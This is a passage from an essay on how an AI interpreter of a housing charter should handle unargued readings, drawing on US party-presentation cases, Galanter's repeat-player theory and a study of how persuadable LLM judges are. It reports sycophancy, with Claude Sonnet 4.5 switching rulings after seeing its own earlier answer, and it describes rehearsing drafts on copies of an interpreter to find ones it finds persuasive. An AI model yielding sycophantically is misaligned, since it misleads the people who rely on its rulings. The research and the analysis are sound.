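The US Supreme Court applied the principle strictly in *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008). A trial judge had sentenced Michael Greenlaw, a member of a Minneapolis drug gang, to 442 months in prison, overlooking a precedent that required 15 years more. Greenlaw appealed because he thought the sentence was too long. The government mentioned the mistake but did not appeal. The appeals court corrected it anyway, raising the sentence to 622 months. A majority of the Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court could not lengthen the sentence when the government had not appealed, even though the justices agreed that the trial judge had plainly got the law wrong.

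Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, described a court as the neutral arbiter of whatever the parties present. A judge who looks for one side's best argument is hard to see as neutral. Ginsburg also relied on the parties' freedom to run their own cases, which rests on the premise that they "know what is best for them". Congress had left senior Justice Department officials to decide which sentences to appeal. Finally, Greenlaw had no fair notice that he was risking 15 more years. If he had known, he might have argued differently or tried to get both sides to drop their appeals.

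Justice Alito argued in dissent that judges who notice a serious error should be free to correct it, and could ask for further briefs if they needed help. He thought the majority had overlooked the public's interest in having courts correct grave errors of law. That interest is stronger when a court is interpreting a founding text than when it is reviewing one man's prison sentence.

Like the tenant's case, *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) concerned people outside the courtroom. Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant in San Jose, collected more than $3.3 million for filing applications she knew could not put her clients on a path to lawful residence. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging immigrants to stay in the country illegally. Her lawyers argued that the law did not cover what she had done and that, if it did, it violated her own rights.

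The appeals court set these arguments aside. It asked three outside organisations whether the law was overbroad, meaning it punished so much protected speech by other people that courts should not enforce it against anyone. It gave the organisations 20 minutes of argument and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer 10, then held the law unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court unanimously sent *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* back to the appeals court. Ginsburg called the principle that the parties frame the issues "supple, not ironclad", and accepted that a court may help a litigant who has no lawyer or correct a party's miscounted deadline. But the appeals court had replaced the parties' case with one of its own. Oyez's commentary on the case calls the outcome frustrating, partly because the Supreme Court had itself reached a decision unrelated to the parties' arguments.

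Justice Thomas added that the overbreadth argument relied entirely on the rights of immigration lawyers, activists, clergy and grandmothers, none of whom was a party. He thought people should normally assert only their own rights. Under that rule, the tenant could not argue for the houseboat families even if she wanted to.

*Clark v. Sweeney* (2025) shows how firmly the Supreme Court holds to the principle that courts should decide the case the parties present. A juror in a murder trial had visited the crime scene and told the other jurors about it. The defendant, Jeremiah Sweeney, claimed only that his lawyer should have had the whole jury questioned. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the ground that the juror, judge and lawyer had all failed. Sweeney had never made that claim, and the state had never had a chance to answer it. The Supreme Court reversed, remarking that judges call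 balls and strikes but "don't get a turn at bat". A commentator on SCOTUSblog objected that the opinion cites no statute or constitutional provision as authority for the principle.

The closest parallel to the tenant's case is *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026). An association of immigration judges challenged a rule requiring them to get approval before giving speeches about their work. Both sides accepted that Congress had sent most federal employment disputes to a special board rather than to the courts, and disagreed only about whether this dispute was one of them. The appeals court held that it was, but sent the case back for evidence on whether the board, which no longer had enough members to act, still worked as Congress had intended. In May 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, because the appeals court had questioned a premise that both sides shared and had not let either side address the court's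 theory.

Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also thought the appeals court was wrong about the law, because a change in the board's membership cannot change what a statute means. If they were right, the judges who challenged the shared premise departed from the text, and an interpreter that questions premises might do the same.

### The same question with a party to argue it

The overbreadth question soon returned in *United States v. Hansen*, which the appeals court had put on hold while it dealt with *Sineneng-Smith*. Helaman Hansen had falsely promised immigrants citizenship through adult adoption, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Hansen*. Hansen himself argued that the law was overbroad, and the appeals court agreed.

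In 2023 the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. It held that the law forbids only purposefully soliciting or facilitating specific acts known to be illegal, and so is not overbroad (SCOTUSblog, *United States v. Hansen*). The government had already proposed a similar reading in Sineneng-Smith's case. Barrett's majority opinion, as quoted in JURIST's *US Supreme Court rules that law criminalizing encouragement of illegal immigration is constitutional* (2023), left any remaining problems to defendants who object to how the law applies to them.

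Defenders of the principle can fairly say that a three-year wait produced an argument between real opponents, but this did not change the appeals court's answer. It held the law overbroad after hearing Hansen, just as it had after hearing the invited organisations, and the result changed only because a higher court read the words differently. The question also came back quickly because prosecutors were still using the law and the people they charged had reason to attack it. Tenants with registered addresses have no reason to attack the interpreter's phrase, however many of them come to court.

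*Hansen* also shows that the everyday meaning of a word isn't always the right one. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court narrowly interprets ban on "encouraging or inducing" immigrants to remain* (2023), the appeals court had given "encourage or induce" its conversational meaning, and the justices chose a narrower one. An advocate for the registered-address test could cite the case in support.

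### The court's power to find the right rule

Another line of Supreme Court cases gives judges more freedom. In *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services* (1991), an investor sued on behalf of a mutual fund without first asking its directors to sue. Many states excuse this step when asking would be futile. The appeals court abolished the excuse for claims under the federal Investment Company Act, although neither side had asked it to. It refused to consider the law of Maryland, where the fund was incorporated, because Kamen had not mentioned it until her reply brief.

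The Supreme Court reversed. It held that once an issue is properly before a court, the court "retains the independent power to identify and apply the proper construction of governing law". The holding is close to the European rule that the court knows the law, but it covers only issues the parties have put before the court.

Two years later the justices applied this power to an assumption that both sides shared, that a 1916 law was still in force. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), insurance agents were trying to stop a bank from selling insurance nationwide through a branch in a small town. The two sides argued over what the law allowed, but the official code had omitted it since 1952, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918.

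The agents would have won if Congress had repealed the law, but they did not argue that it had, even when the appeals court invited them to. After the court ordered further briefs, they asked it to resolve the question but took no position on the answer. The appeals court then held that Congress had repealed the law. The Supreme Court agreed unanimously that the appeals court could raise the question, because a court need not accept the parties' agreement about what the law is. But it found that the law was still in force, because the apparent repeal came from misplaced quotation marks in the 1916 act.

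The most famous American example is *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). A passing train injured Harry Tompkins as he walked beside the track in Pennsylvania. For almost a century, federal courts had decided many such cases under their own general principles instead of state law. Neither side asked the Supreme Court to end that practice, but the Court ended it anyway, and the ruling still governs thousands of cases.

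These decisions are hard to reconcile fully with the party presentation cases. Roughly, a court may correct the parties on the law when it decides a question they have raised, or one it must answer first, but it may not replace their question with another. It should also let the parties comment, as the appeals court did in the Oregon case and failed to do in *Margolin*.

On that approach the interpreter could ask what "home" means in the tenant's case, because the clause has to apply before anyone can ask whether her hearing was fair. But unlike the Oregon question, which could decide the whole case, this one makes no difference to her, because the flat is her home on either reading. So even a court that takes a broad view of its powers has no need to rule on what "home" means.

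It also doesn't need to define the word. The interpreter could write that the flat is the tenant's home and stop there. The damage comes from adding "meaning the registered address", and from later rulings that treat the addition as something the interpreter decided. A footnote in *Kamen* suggests that if a court decides an issue on incomplete law because a party raised the rest too late, it should avoid writing an opinion that looks like binding precedent on that issue. An AI interpreter could follow a stricter version and mark every reading as either argued or assumed. Several hundred assumed readings would then carry no weight against the houseboat family.

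### A judge's duty to everyone else

In *The Limits of Advocacy* (2009), the law professor Amanda Frost defended a wider role for judges. Frost argued that the parties should control how a court settles their dispute, but have no right to control how it states the law for everybody else. If they leave out an argument, a court that follows them may issue an inaccurate statement of law that binds people who had no say. Frost therefore thought judges should raise a missing issue when they would otherwise misstate the law, and used *Erie* as an example of something American judges already do often.

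The best reply to Frost is that judges who choose their own questions often get them wrong. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's answer in the Oregon case, and in *Hansen* it rejected the answer that another appeals court had first given in Sineneng-Smith's case. Two justices thought the court in *Margolin* was wrong too. The sample is biased, since the Supreme Court mostly takes cases in which it suspects an error, and the appeals court in *Greenlaw* was right about the law. Still, these cases give judges reason to be cautious about ruling on a point nobody has argued, even when they are confident.

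The other reasons for the principle are weaker for an AI interpreter. It doesn't choose a side if it looks for missing readings in every case under a published rule. It can also give notice on the first day, whereas Greenlaw learned of his extra 15 years from the judgment. The parties' freedom to run their own case still matters, because a tenant facing eviction should not have to wait while lawyers argue about boats. The interpreter can respect that freedom by deciding the tenant's case at once, without defining "home", and sending the definition to a separate hearing.

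### Cases that end too early, and cases that are not real

Even when an excluded family does sue, the interpreter may never rule on its argument. If the harbour authority sees that the houseboat family has a good lawyer, it can offer them a registered mooring and some money, which most families in their position would sensibly accept. The registered-address test then still applies to every other removal. If the authority settles nine in ten of the serious challenges, the interpreter will hear the objection once in 50,000 rulings instead of once in 5,000.

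Even if the authority is acting in good faith, it may settle the cases it expects to lose, as any careful litigant would. The interpreter then sees mainly the weak challenges, and upholds the phrase more often than it would if every challenge reached it.

Collusion between litigants is rarer and worse. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a landlord asked a tenant to sue him for breaking the federal rent controls. The tenant had never met the lawyer who appeared in his name. The landlord won a ruling that the controls were unconstitutional. The trial court refused the government's request to reopen the case, but the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because there had been no real dispute. American procedure guards against some such arrangements. According to the *Kamen* opinion, a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf in federal court must state that the suit is not a collusive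 attempt to get into that court.

A housing agency that wanted to strengthen the registered-address test could bring or invite an easy case against a friendly opponent. An operator could look for warning signs, such as one side paying for both lawyers or a party who never answers the other's main point. Looking for these signs would not help with the original tenant's case, because both sides there are honest and have no reason to argue over the word's meaning.

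### Inviting someone to argue

Courts sometimes appoint an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"), a person who is not a party to the case, to make an argument that no party is making. When *Greenlaw* reached the Supreme Court, the government agreed with Greenlaw that the appeals court had been wrong, so the justices invited a lawyer, Jay Jorgensen, to defend the appeals court's decision.

Jorgensen proposed a reading that nobody had raised in the case before. He argued that once either side appeals, the sentencing statute requires the appeals court to send back any sentence imposed in violation of law, whichever side the correction helps. The majority rejected this argument as "clever and complex, but ultimately unpersuasive". Still, his brief is good evidence that an advocate without a client can find readings the parties have missed.

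*Dickerson v. United States* (2000) is a better-known example. In 1968 Congress had passed a law allowing federal courts to admit any voluntary confession, even if the police had not given the warnings that *Miranda v. Arizona* requires. The Justice Department thought the law unconstitutional and would not defend it, so the Supreme Court invited Paul Cassell, a law professor who had long argued for the law, to defend it instead. The justices rejected his argument seven to two, but they had heard a serious case for the law before ruling.

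An addendum to the *Sineneng-Smith* opinion lists ten cases between 2015 and 2020 in which the Supreme Court appointed an amicus. In nine, the side that had won in the lower court was no longer willing to defend all or part of the decision. In the tenth, the justices wanted argument about whether they had the power to hear the case. So in all ten, the justices could see which position lacked an advocate. In the tenant's case, neither side has abandoned a position, and an interpreter that finds "registered address" the natural reading has no reason to invite an amicus to argue for another.

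An uninvited amicus might notice a reading that no litigant has argued, but courts give its arguments less attention than the litigants'. In *Kamen*, the federal securities regulator argued as an amicus that shareholders could not use that part of the act to sue on a fund's behalf. The Supreme Court left the question undecided because it does not ordinarily address issues that only an amicus has raised. An AI interpreter would need to address readings of the charter even when only an amicus raises them. Otherwise it could receive a correct reading and never respond to it.

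The choice of advocate matters too. Katherine Shaw observed in *Friends of the Court* (2016) that the Supreme Court's invitations usually go to former clerks of the justices. These lawyers are very able, but they learned to read legal texts while working for the justices, so they may read them the same way. An operator that always appointed another copy of the interpreter would have a worse version of this problem.

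### Letting in the people affected

The houseboat families could speak for themselves if the interpreter let them intervene, that is, join a case that other people started. Their advantages over an appointed lawyer are that they know how people live on boats and will still care about the answer after the hearing ends.

First, the people who fall outside a reading have to find out about the case. Someone living on a boat wouldn't see a threat in a dispute over whether two days was enough time to prepare for a hearing about a flat. The interpreter would have to publish the reading it plans to apply, with a plain description of who falls outside it. Even then, the usual way to reach people is to write to their registered addresses, which these people don't have. Notices at moorings, hostels and caravan sites would reach some of them.

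Groups also differ in how well they can organise. Boat owners may have an association with a lawyer, while lodgers whose landlords won't let them register probably don't. If only the boat owners take part, the interpreter might adopt a reading that covers boats but not rented rooms.

Thomas's opinion in *Sineneng-Smith* mentions a limited exception that lets a litigant in American courts assert someone else's rights if the two have a close relationship and something substantial hinders the other person from coming to court. A charter could allow a tenants' union or a hostel to speak for unregistered residents on similar terms.

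### An advocate for each reading

Assigning advocates to readings instead of parties, as in the AI debate hearing on the word "home", is more reliable. Each advocate argues its assigned reading whether or not that reading would help the tenant or the agency, and neither can settle because neither has a client who could accept an offer.

The natural time for this is the first ruling in which the interpreter replaces the charter's word with its own phrase, when no precedents yet support the phrase. Software could flag each replacement by comparing the ruling with the charter. Many would be harmless, so the operator would need a way to choose which ones deserve a hearing. The operator could have a model describe people for whom the word and the phrase might give different results, as the table of four groups does for "home". If the model finds any, such as families who live on boats, the operator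 appoints the advocates. Otherwise, no hearing is necessary.

An advocate without a client also has weaknesses. Thomas, quoting an earlier ruling, complained that overbreadth cases produce an "endless stream of fanciful hypotheticals". Advocates arguing about imaginary boats might produce them too, and they would miss practical details that a real family would mention, such as whether the harbour office ever let boat dwellers register. A final ruling based on imagined facts could be as wrong as the original phrase.

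For that reason, if the advocate for "where a person lives" shows that the reading is serious, the interpreter should usually stop defining "home" as the registered address and record the question as open. It can then answer the question when a case depends on it, with the affected family present. The Supreme Court did something similar in *Hansen*, where it left the remaining hard cases to the people they would affect. But the family must be able to get its case heard, which it can't do if an official turns it away for having no registered address.

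### Who draws up the list

Someone has to list the readings before anyone can assign advocates to them. In the debate hearing, models from other developers add readings that the interpreter and the parties left out. Members of the public should also be able to propose a reading at any time, as long as they describe a case where it would matter.

An operator can estimate how many readings are still missing with a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one model lists eight serious readings of a clause and another, working separately, lists six, with four on both lists. The second model found half of the first model's readings, so its six are probably about half of all the readings, which would make the total about 12. The two lists together contain ten readings, so about two are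 missing.

The estimate assumes that the two models search independently. If all six of the second model's readings appear among the first model's eight, the same calculation gives a total of eight, which suggests that nothing is missing. Both models may have missed the same readings, though, so the method can show that a list is too short but can't confirm that it is complete. Having a human historian or a tenants' adviser write one of the lists would make shared omissions less likely.

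Another check works even if no one has thought of the right reading. Reviewers usually sample rulings, but a family told that it has no "home" may never apply for a ruling. The operator could instead sample removals from the harbour's towing records and the housing agency's eviction files, and ask in each case who was living there and whether they got a hearing. If people keep losing the place where they sleep and getting no hearing, the reviewer should ask why the clause did not protect them.

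## What happens when one side has the better advocate

Even when somebody argues the right reading, they may argue it badly. The houseboat family hires a lawyer once and takes the one it can afford, while the harbour authority appears before the interpreter every month with lawyers who know every ruling on the removal clause. The authority may therefore win cases it should lose. It can also influence which cases the interpreter decides, and so change what the charter means in practice even if every hearing is fair.

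### Playing for rules

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) divides litigants into one-shotters and repeat players. A one-shotter, such as a divorcing spouse or an injured driver, goes to court once with a lot at stake. A repeat player, such as an insurer or a prosecutor, has many similar cases and little at stake in any one of them. Repeat players write the standard contracts, keep the records and have specialists on hand. They also get to know the court's staff. One study that Galanter cites described a court clerk who saw the same creditors so often that he became more receptive to their version of events than to the debtors'.

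Repeat players also care about how a ruling will affect their future cases. A parent fighting for custody of an only child has no interest in how the ruling will affect other parents, but an insurer will face the same rule hundreds of times. Galanter expected repeat players to settle cases likely to produce a rule that hurts them, and to litigate or appeal those likely to produce a rule that helps them. One-shotters usually accept the settlement money, so the cases that become precedents tend to benefit repeat players even if no judge treats anyone unfairly.

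Galanter's best example comes from Stewart Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers and their dealers. The Good Faith Act let dealers sue a manufacturer that had cancelled their franchise. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide how it treated every other dealer. It could also choose which cases to fight, settling those where the facts favoured the dealer.

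The same thing could happen to an AI interpreter. Suppose 100 families lose boats that nobody had registered as homes. Sixty had lived on board for years, and forty had used their boats mainly at weekends. The interpreter has no fixed view yet, and would rule for 90% of the first group and 20% of the second.

| | Rulings | Won by families |
|---|---|---|
| Every case reaches the interpreter | 100 | 62 (62%) |
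| The authority settles nine in ten of the strong cases | 46 | about 13 (29%) |

The interpreter is equally fair in both rows, but in the lower row families on boats usually lose. If it consults those rulings in the next boat case, it may start to treat boats as doubtful homes and rule against some families with strong cases too. Human judges can make this mistake, but an AI interpreter that reads all its earlier rulings before each new one is more prone to it.

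Galanter called his essay speculative and listed several limits to its argument. Legal tradition and judges' own preferences also shape the rules. A repeat player can't fight every case, and few cases depend on a disputed rule. Its staff may not follow the best strategy either, since a claims manager may prefer losing a big case in court to taking the blame for settling it. Some repeat players also lack power, such as Galanter's example of the homeless alcoholic whom the police keep arresting.

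### Who wins on appeal

Researchers have mostly tested Galanter's ideas by counting who wins. Raw counts can be misleading because appeals courts uphold most decisions, so whoever won in the lower court usually wins again. Researchers therefore use net advantage, which is a litigant's success rate when it appeals minus its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it. If a litigant wins 50% of its own appeals and its opponents win 20% of theirs, its net advantage is +30.

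Songer and Sheehan applied this measure in 1992 to decisions from 1986 in three of the twelve federal appeals circuits. Songer, Sheehan and Haire, in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, set their results beside those of a study of the US Supreme Court from 1953 to 1988:

| Litigant | Appeals courts | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | +45.1 | +35.9 |
| Big business | +5.9 | −19.3 |
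| Other business | +1.6 | −11.9 |
| Individuals | −18.2 | −17.4 |

Songer and colleagues then examined all the circuits from 1925 to 1988 and found that the stronger parties had a consistent advantage, even after accounting for the judges' politics. But in the U.S. Supreme Court, apart from the federal government's success, the winners depended more on whether the justices were liberal or conservative than on who had more resources. In the Philippine Supreme Court, individuals did better than governments or businesses.

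Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, was unconvinced by work of this kind and thought nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation. His complaint is reasonable when applied to win rates, since the government may win because it has better lawyers, because it appeals only strong cases, or because the law favours it.

Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, tried to separate these explanations using 4,736 judges' votes from 1997 to 2002 and interviews with about 60 appeals judges. They scored each side's lawyers on the arguing lawyer's earlier appeals, the prestige of that lawyer's law school and the size of the team. An appellant whose lawyers' advantage over the other side's was one standard deviation above the mean was 8 percentage points more likely to get a judge's vote than one whose lawyers' advantage was one standard deviation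 below it. The gap shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for the type of party on each side, so about half of the apparent effect of better lawyers may have come from the clients who can hire them.

Choosing cases mattered more for the federal government. It was defending an appeal in 47% of the votes and bringing one in only 6%. When it appealed, a judge was 36 percentage points more likely to vote for the appellant than in cases without the government, even allowing for its lawyers' quality. When it defended, the appellant's chance fell by only 7 points. Several judges said this was because the government drops its weak cases. Galanter cites a similar pattern, in which the government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs.

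Szmer and colleagues found no sign that other powerful litigants gained from choosing which cases to appeal, but their test could detect only that kind of choice. The car manufacturers settled cases before there was a ruling to appeal, so those cases are not in the data.

Studies of specialist advocates at the Supreme Court disagree about how much the lawyer affects the outcome. According to Szmer and colleagues, McGuire (1998) found that the federal government's advantage disappears after allowing for its lawyers' experience, while Black and Owens (2012) found an advantage well beyond what experience explains. Other researchers found that expert lawyers give better oral arguments and that the justices borrow more wording from those lawyers' briefs, though the justices may borrow mostly from briefs they already agree with. Borrowed wording is a particular concern here because "home, meaning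 the registered address" is the kind of phrase a skilled advocate might supply.

### Every fifth murder defendant

Good lawyers tend to end up with strong cases, so the best evidence of how much the lawyer matters comes from a court that assigned lawyers almost at random. From April 1993, Philadelphia assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defenders' office, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compares 480 defendants assigned to the public defenders with 2,677 assigned to appointed lawyers, in cases from 1994 to 2005.

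Some defendants later changed lawyers, often because of a conflict of interest. At the next stage, 59.2% of those assigned to a public defender still had one, and 15.5% of the others had acquired one. The original assignment therefore raised the chance of having a public defender at that stage by 43.7 percentage points. It reduced the rate of life sentences from 26.2% to 19.5%, or 6.7 points. Since the assignment changed the lawyer in fewer than half of the cases, the effect of actually having a public defender must be larger. Dividing 6.7 by 0.437 gives about 15 points.

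After adjusting for the defendant's record and the charges, Anderson and Heaton estimate that public defenders reduced life sentences by 16 percentage points, or 62%. Public defenders also reduced murder convictions by 19% and expected time in prison by 24%. The estimate for murder convictions is the least certain of these, because without the adjustments it is about half as large and could be due to chance.

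The usual method, which compares defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, would have missed most of this effect. It shows a reduction in life sentences of under 5 percentage points and no effect on murder convictions. Case selection can therefore hide the effect of an advocate's skill as well as exaggerate it.

Part of the public defenders' skill was choosing which cases to fight. Their clients were no less likely to be guilty of something, but were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, probably to lesser charges. Haire, Lindquist and Hartley similarly argue in *Attorney Expertise, Litigant Success, and Judicial Decisionmaking* that lawyers need to know both the court and the subject to judge whether an appeal is worth bringing. Galanter's repeat player makes such choices across many cases, so a good lawyer gives a single client part of the same advantage.

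The appointed lawyers may have been just as able, but the city paid them so little that thorough preparation made no economic sense, and they worked largely alone. Public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs and had investigators. Two copies of the same AI model acting as advocates can also differ in how much preparation their owners pay for.

A murder trial is mostly about facts, but in the harbour authority's case everybody agrees that the family lived on the boat, so an investigator can't help the authority much. To find out how much advocates matter when only the law is in dispute, researchers need cases with the same facts but different advocates.

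### Twenty AI judges and four advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with AI systems as both advocates and judges. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer, so the advocates had a chance to influence the outcome.

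GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. For each side, they each wrote five arguments from the facts and the legal question alone, and five more after also seeing a summary of the arguments from the real case. Each advocate wrote 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

The judges were 20 configurations of large and small models, some with more reasoning effort than others. In each trial the judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and named the winner. The advocates could not answer each other. Each judge saw the same 1,200 trials, for a total of 24,000.

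Persuadability is how far a judge's decision depends on which advocate argued, with the merits held fixed. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, Suttle and Lillis define it as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

Suppose GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o meet 100 times before one judge, and GPT-5.1 wins 75. The score is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. It would be 0 if each won 50 and 0.5 if one won every time. The experimenters assigned the advocates to sides at random so that neither got the better side more often. A high score must therefore come from the arguments. They then averaged the scores for all six pairs of advocates for each judge.

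Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. The stronger advocate won about 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate for a given judge met the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. For the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that range was about 66% to 79%.

These are close cases, and an advocate should matter less when the text is clear. But if the better advocate always works for the same side, a 70% chance of winning each close case gives that side an even higher chance of winning most of them. Suppose the interpreter settles the status of boats by following the majority of its first nine rulings, and the merits are evenly balanced. With equal advocates, the authority has a 50% chance of getting that majority. If it wins each ruling 70% of the time, its chance of getting the majority is 90%. Hearing more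 cases makes the advantage larger because the errors all favor the same side.

Suttle points out that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than this, since finding out would mean experimenting on judges. All the models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When a low score is a bad sign

GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest average score when it ran with minimal reasoning. It might have been forming its own view of each case, or its decisions might have been close to random. A judge that tosses a coin scores zero because neither advocate can sway it, and so would the worst judge in Froeb and colleagues' model of noisy judges.

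Suttle and Lillis used one-sided trials to distinguish between these explanations. A judge first decided the case without reading any arguments. It then started over and read a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had ruled against. A judge that relies on its own analysis should often reach the same decision, but one that can't weigh arguments will probably accept the only one it reads.

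GPT-5-nano changed its answer 82% of the time. Mistral Small and Magistral Small, which had also looked hard to persuade, changed theirs 75% and 86%. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed only 7% to 19%. So the large models' low scores seem to reflect their own judgments, while these small models mostly couldn't tell which of two opposed arguments was better.

In another version, the judge saw its own first answer before the opposing argument, as it would in a conversation. This made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more likely to change its answer. With the larger of its two reasoning budgets, it switched in 55% of trials, compared with 11% when it saw only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, which matters less when two advocates want opposite things. An AI interpreter should therefore never discuss its draft ruling with one party alone.

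An interpreter's independent judgment is useful only if it is sound. An interpreter that already takes "home" to mean "registered address" and changes its mind only 7% of the time would score well on a test of persuadability but keep its misreading. Because the 15 cases have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show when the large models should have changed their minds. An operator would need to repeat the one-sided trials with clauses whose meaning experts agree on, and check that the interpreter gives up wrong readings but not correct ones.

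### The order of the arguments

Suttle and Lillis also repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the sides in the opposite order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of the trials, depending on the judge. Only a minority of the judges consistently favoured one position, either first or second. The others seem to have changed their answers less predictably.

Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher reasoning setting gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time, so two separate runs would disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases. Only 11% changed when the order did, so there is no clear evidence of an order effect for Gemini. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, also with the larger reasoning budget, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but 18% changed, so order probably did matter. GPT-5-nano's 58% is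 close to the 50% that coin-tossing would produce.

### Better law or better prose

A persuadable judge is less worrying if the stronger advocates win by raising legal points the judge had missed than if they win by writing better. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to tell which was happening.

GPT-4o argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had seen the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won 56% to 68% of the time before four different judges. GPT-5.1 gained less from the same help, winning 51% to 59% of the time. The informed copy came out ahead in all eight comparisons, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the comparisons were independent. They are not fully independent, because they involve the same two advocates, but the pattern is fairly good evidence that legal content matters. The larger gain for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, is consistent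 with this.

The judges were usually easier to persuade in the American cases than in the Irish ones, though the difference was statistically significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons. Models probably know more American law, so the difference may mean they can recognise a good legal argument when they know the subject.

Other results suggest that something besides legal quality influenced the AI judges. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100, barely better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, as the AI judges did, but the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The four small and mid-sized Qwen configurations favoured whichever side made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured whichever made fewer. Human judges may have similar habits. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (Samaha,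 Heise and Sisk, 2020) found no evidence in three federal appeals courts that short briefs are more persuasive, and some evidence that long ones are more persuasive when appellants file them.

The odds of winning were about a third lower for arguments that relied mainly on a law's purpose than for arguments that relied mainly on its text. This could matter to the houseboat family, which can argue from the text but rests much of its case on what the clause is for. Suttle and Lillis caution that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, in which case the lower odds would reflect their weak position rather than their choice of argument.

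### Giving both sides the same advocate

The simplest remedy is for the operator to give both sides copies of the same AI advocate. This would remove the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as advocates, which decided many close cases in these experiments, and it would help families without a lawyer the most.

The harbour authority might still want to use its own lawyers and a better model. A ban would be hard to defend, because people should be able to choose who speaks for them. A better rule would let the parties file what they like, but send every new argument to both public advocates before they write theirs. If the authority's lawyers find a useful passage in the drafting history, the family's advocate then has time to answer it. The authority would still have some advantage in presentation, but it could no longer surprise the other side.

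Drawing lots for the advocates and then swapping them, as in the debate hearing on the word "home", would help with what remains. The operator can also remove the names of the parties and their lawyers before the interpreter reads the arguments. Several appeals judges interviewed by Szmer and colleagues trusted government lawyers more than their opponents, and an interpreter that remembers past cases could similarly come to give the harbour authority's arguments more weight. Removing names won't always hide who is arguing, because only the harbour authority is likely to defend towing a boat.

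Drawing lots also lets the operator keep measuring persuadability in real cases. If two advocates are equally good, or the judge ignores the difference between them, one advocate would rarely win more than 55% of 400 hearings. If one wins 60%, the operator knows that skill is affecting the rulings, even though nobody knows which rulings were wrong.

The interpreter should also hear each case in both orders, starting fresh each time. No human court can do this with otherwise identical judges. If the two results agree, the order probably didn't decide the case. If they differ, the operator can run both versions several more times, and send the case to a human panel if there is still no clear answer. For the large models, this would affect roughly one in six close cases, or fewer. But a much better advocate can win in both orders, so the operator also needs to have the advocates switch sides,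 which brings the total to four hearings for each pair of readings.

### The same model is not the same chance

Two litigants with the same model may still be very unequal, because one may have more money, better information and more choice about which cases to bring.

A richer side can afford more attempts at a persuasive argument. Suppose one draft in 100 contains an argument that the interpreter finds especially convincing. A family that can afford ten drafts has about a 10% chance of getting one, while an authority that can afford 500 has over a 99% chance. The authority would find that draft by testing each one on its own copy of the interpreter's model. Human judges don't let lawyers rehearse on them this way. The operator can give each side's public advocate the same number of drafts and rehearsals, and share the results with both. But if the interpreter runs on a model that anybody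 can use, the operator can't easily stop the authority from testing more drafts in private.

Information has a measurable effect even between identical advocates, as GPT-4o's wins against itself show. The harbour authority has the arguments from every earlier dispute about boats, including those that nearly beat it, while a new family starts with none of them. The operator could reduce this advantage by giving both advocates a public archive of every argument filed about the charter, with private details removed. The archive would not include the authority's internal records, some of which could matter even in a dispute about what the charter means. For example, a memo might show that the authority's officials used to treat houseboats as homes.

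Better advocates don't stop the authority from choosing which cases are heard. In the 100-boat example, the advocates could be evenly matched in all 46 hearings and families would still win only 29% of the rulings. The authority may settle more often once families have good AI advocates, because more of them could win. An operator can limit the damage by telling the interpreter to give no weight to how often a side has won. The operator could also require the authority to report the facts of every removal dispute it settles. The interpreter would then know that 54 of the 60 families who had lived on their boats for years never appeared in its record.

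## Who would bring and pay for a challenge

The 54 families missing from the interpreter's record at least got a settlement. Most people harmed by a misreading get nothing and don't complain, because a challenge would cost more than they could win.

### Why nobody sues over 20

Suppose the interpreter reads "fair hearing" as letting an agency charge people for a copy of their own file. The fee is 20, and 1,000 people pay it each year. One of them believes the charter makes the file free. A challenge would cost 100, mostly for a lawyer's time, and has a 0.3 chance of success. A win saves the challenger 20, so the expected result is

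0.3 × 20 − 100 = −94.

If the losing side repaid the challenger's costs after a win, it would be

0.3 × (20 + 100) − 100 = −64.

The challenger breaks even if a win pays about 313 on top of the stake, because 0.3 × (20 + 313) is about 100.

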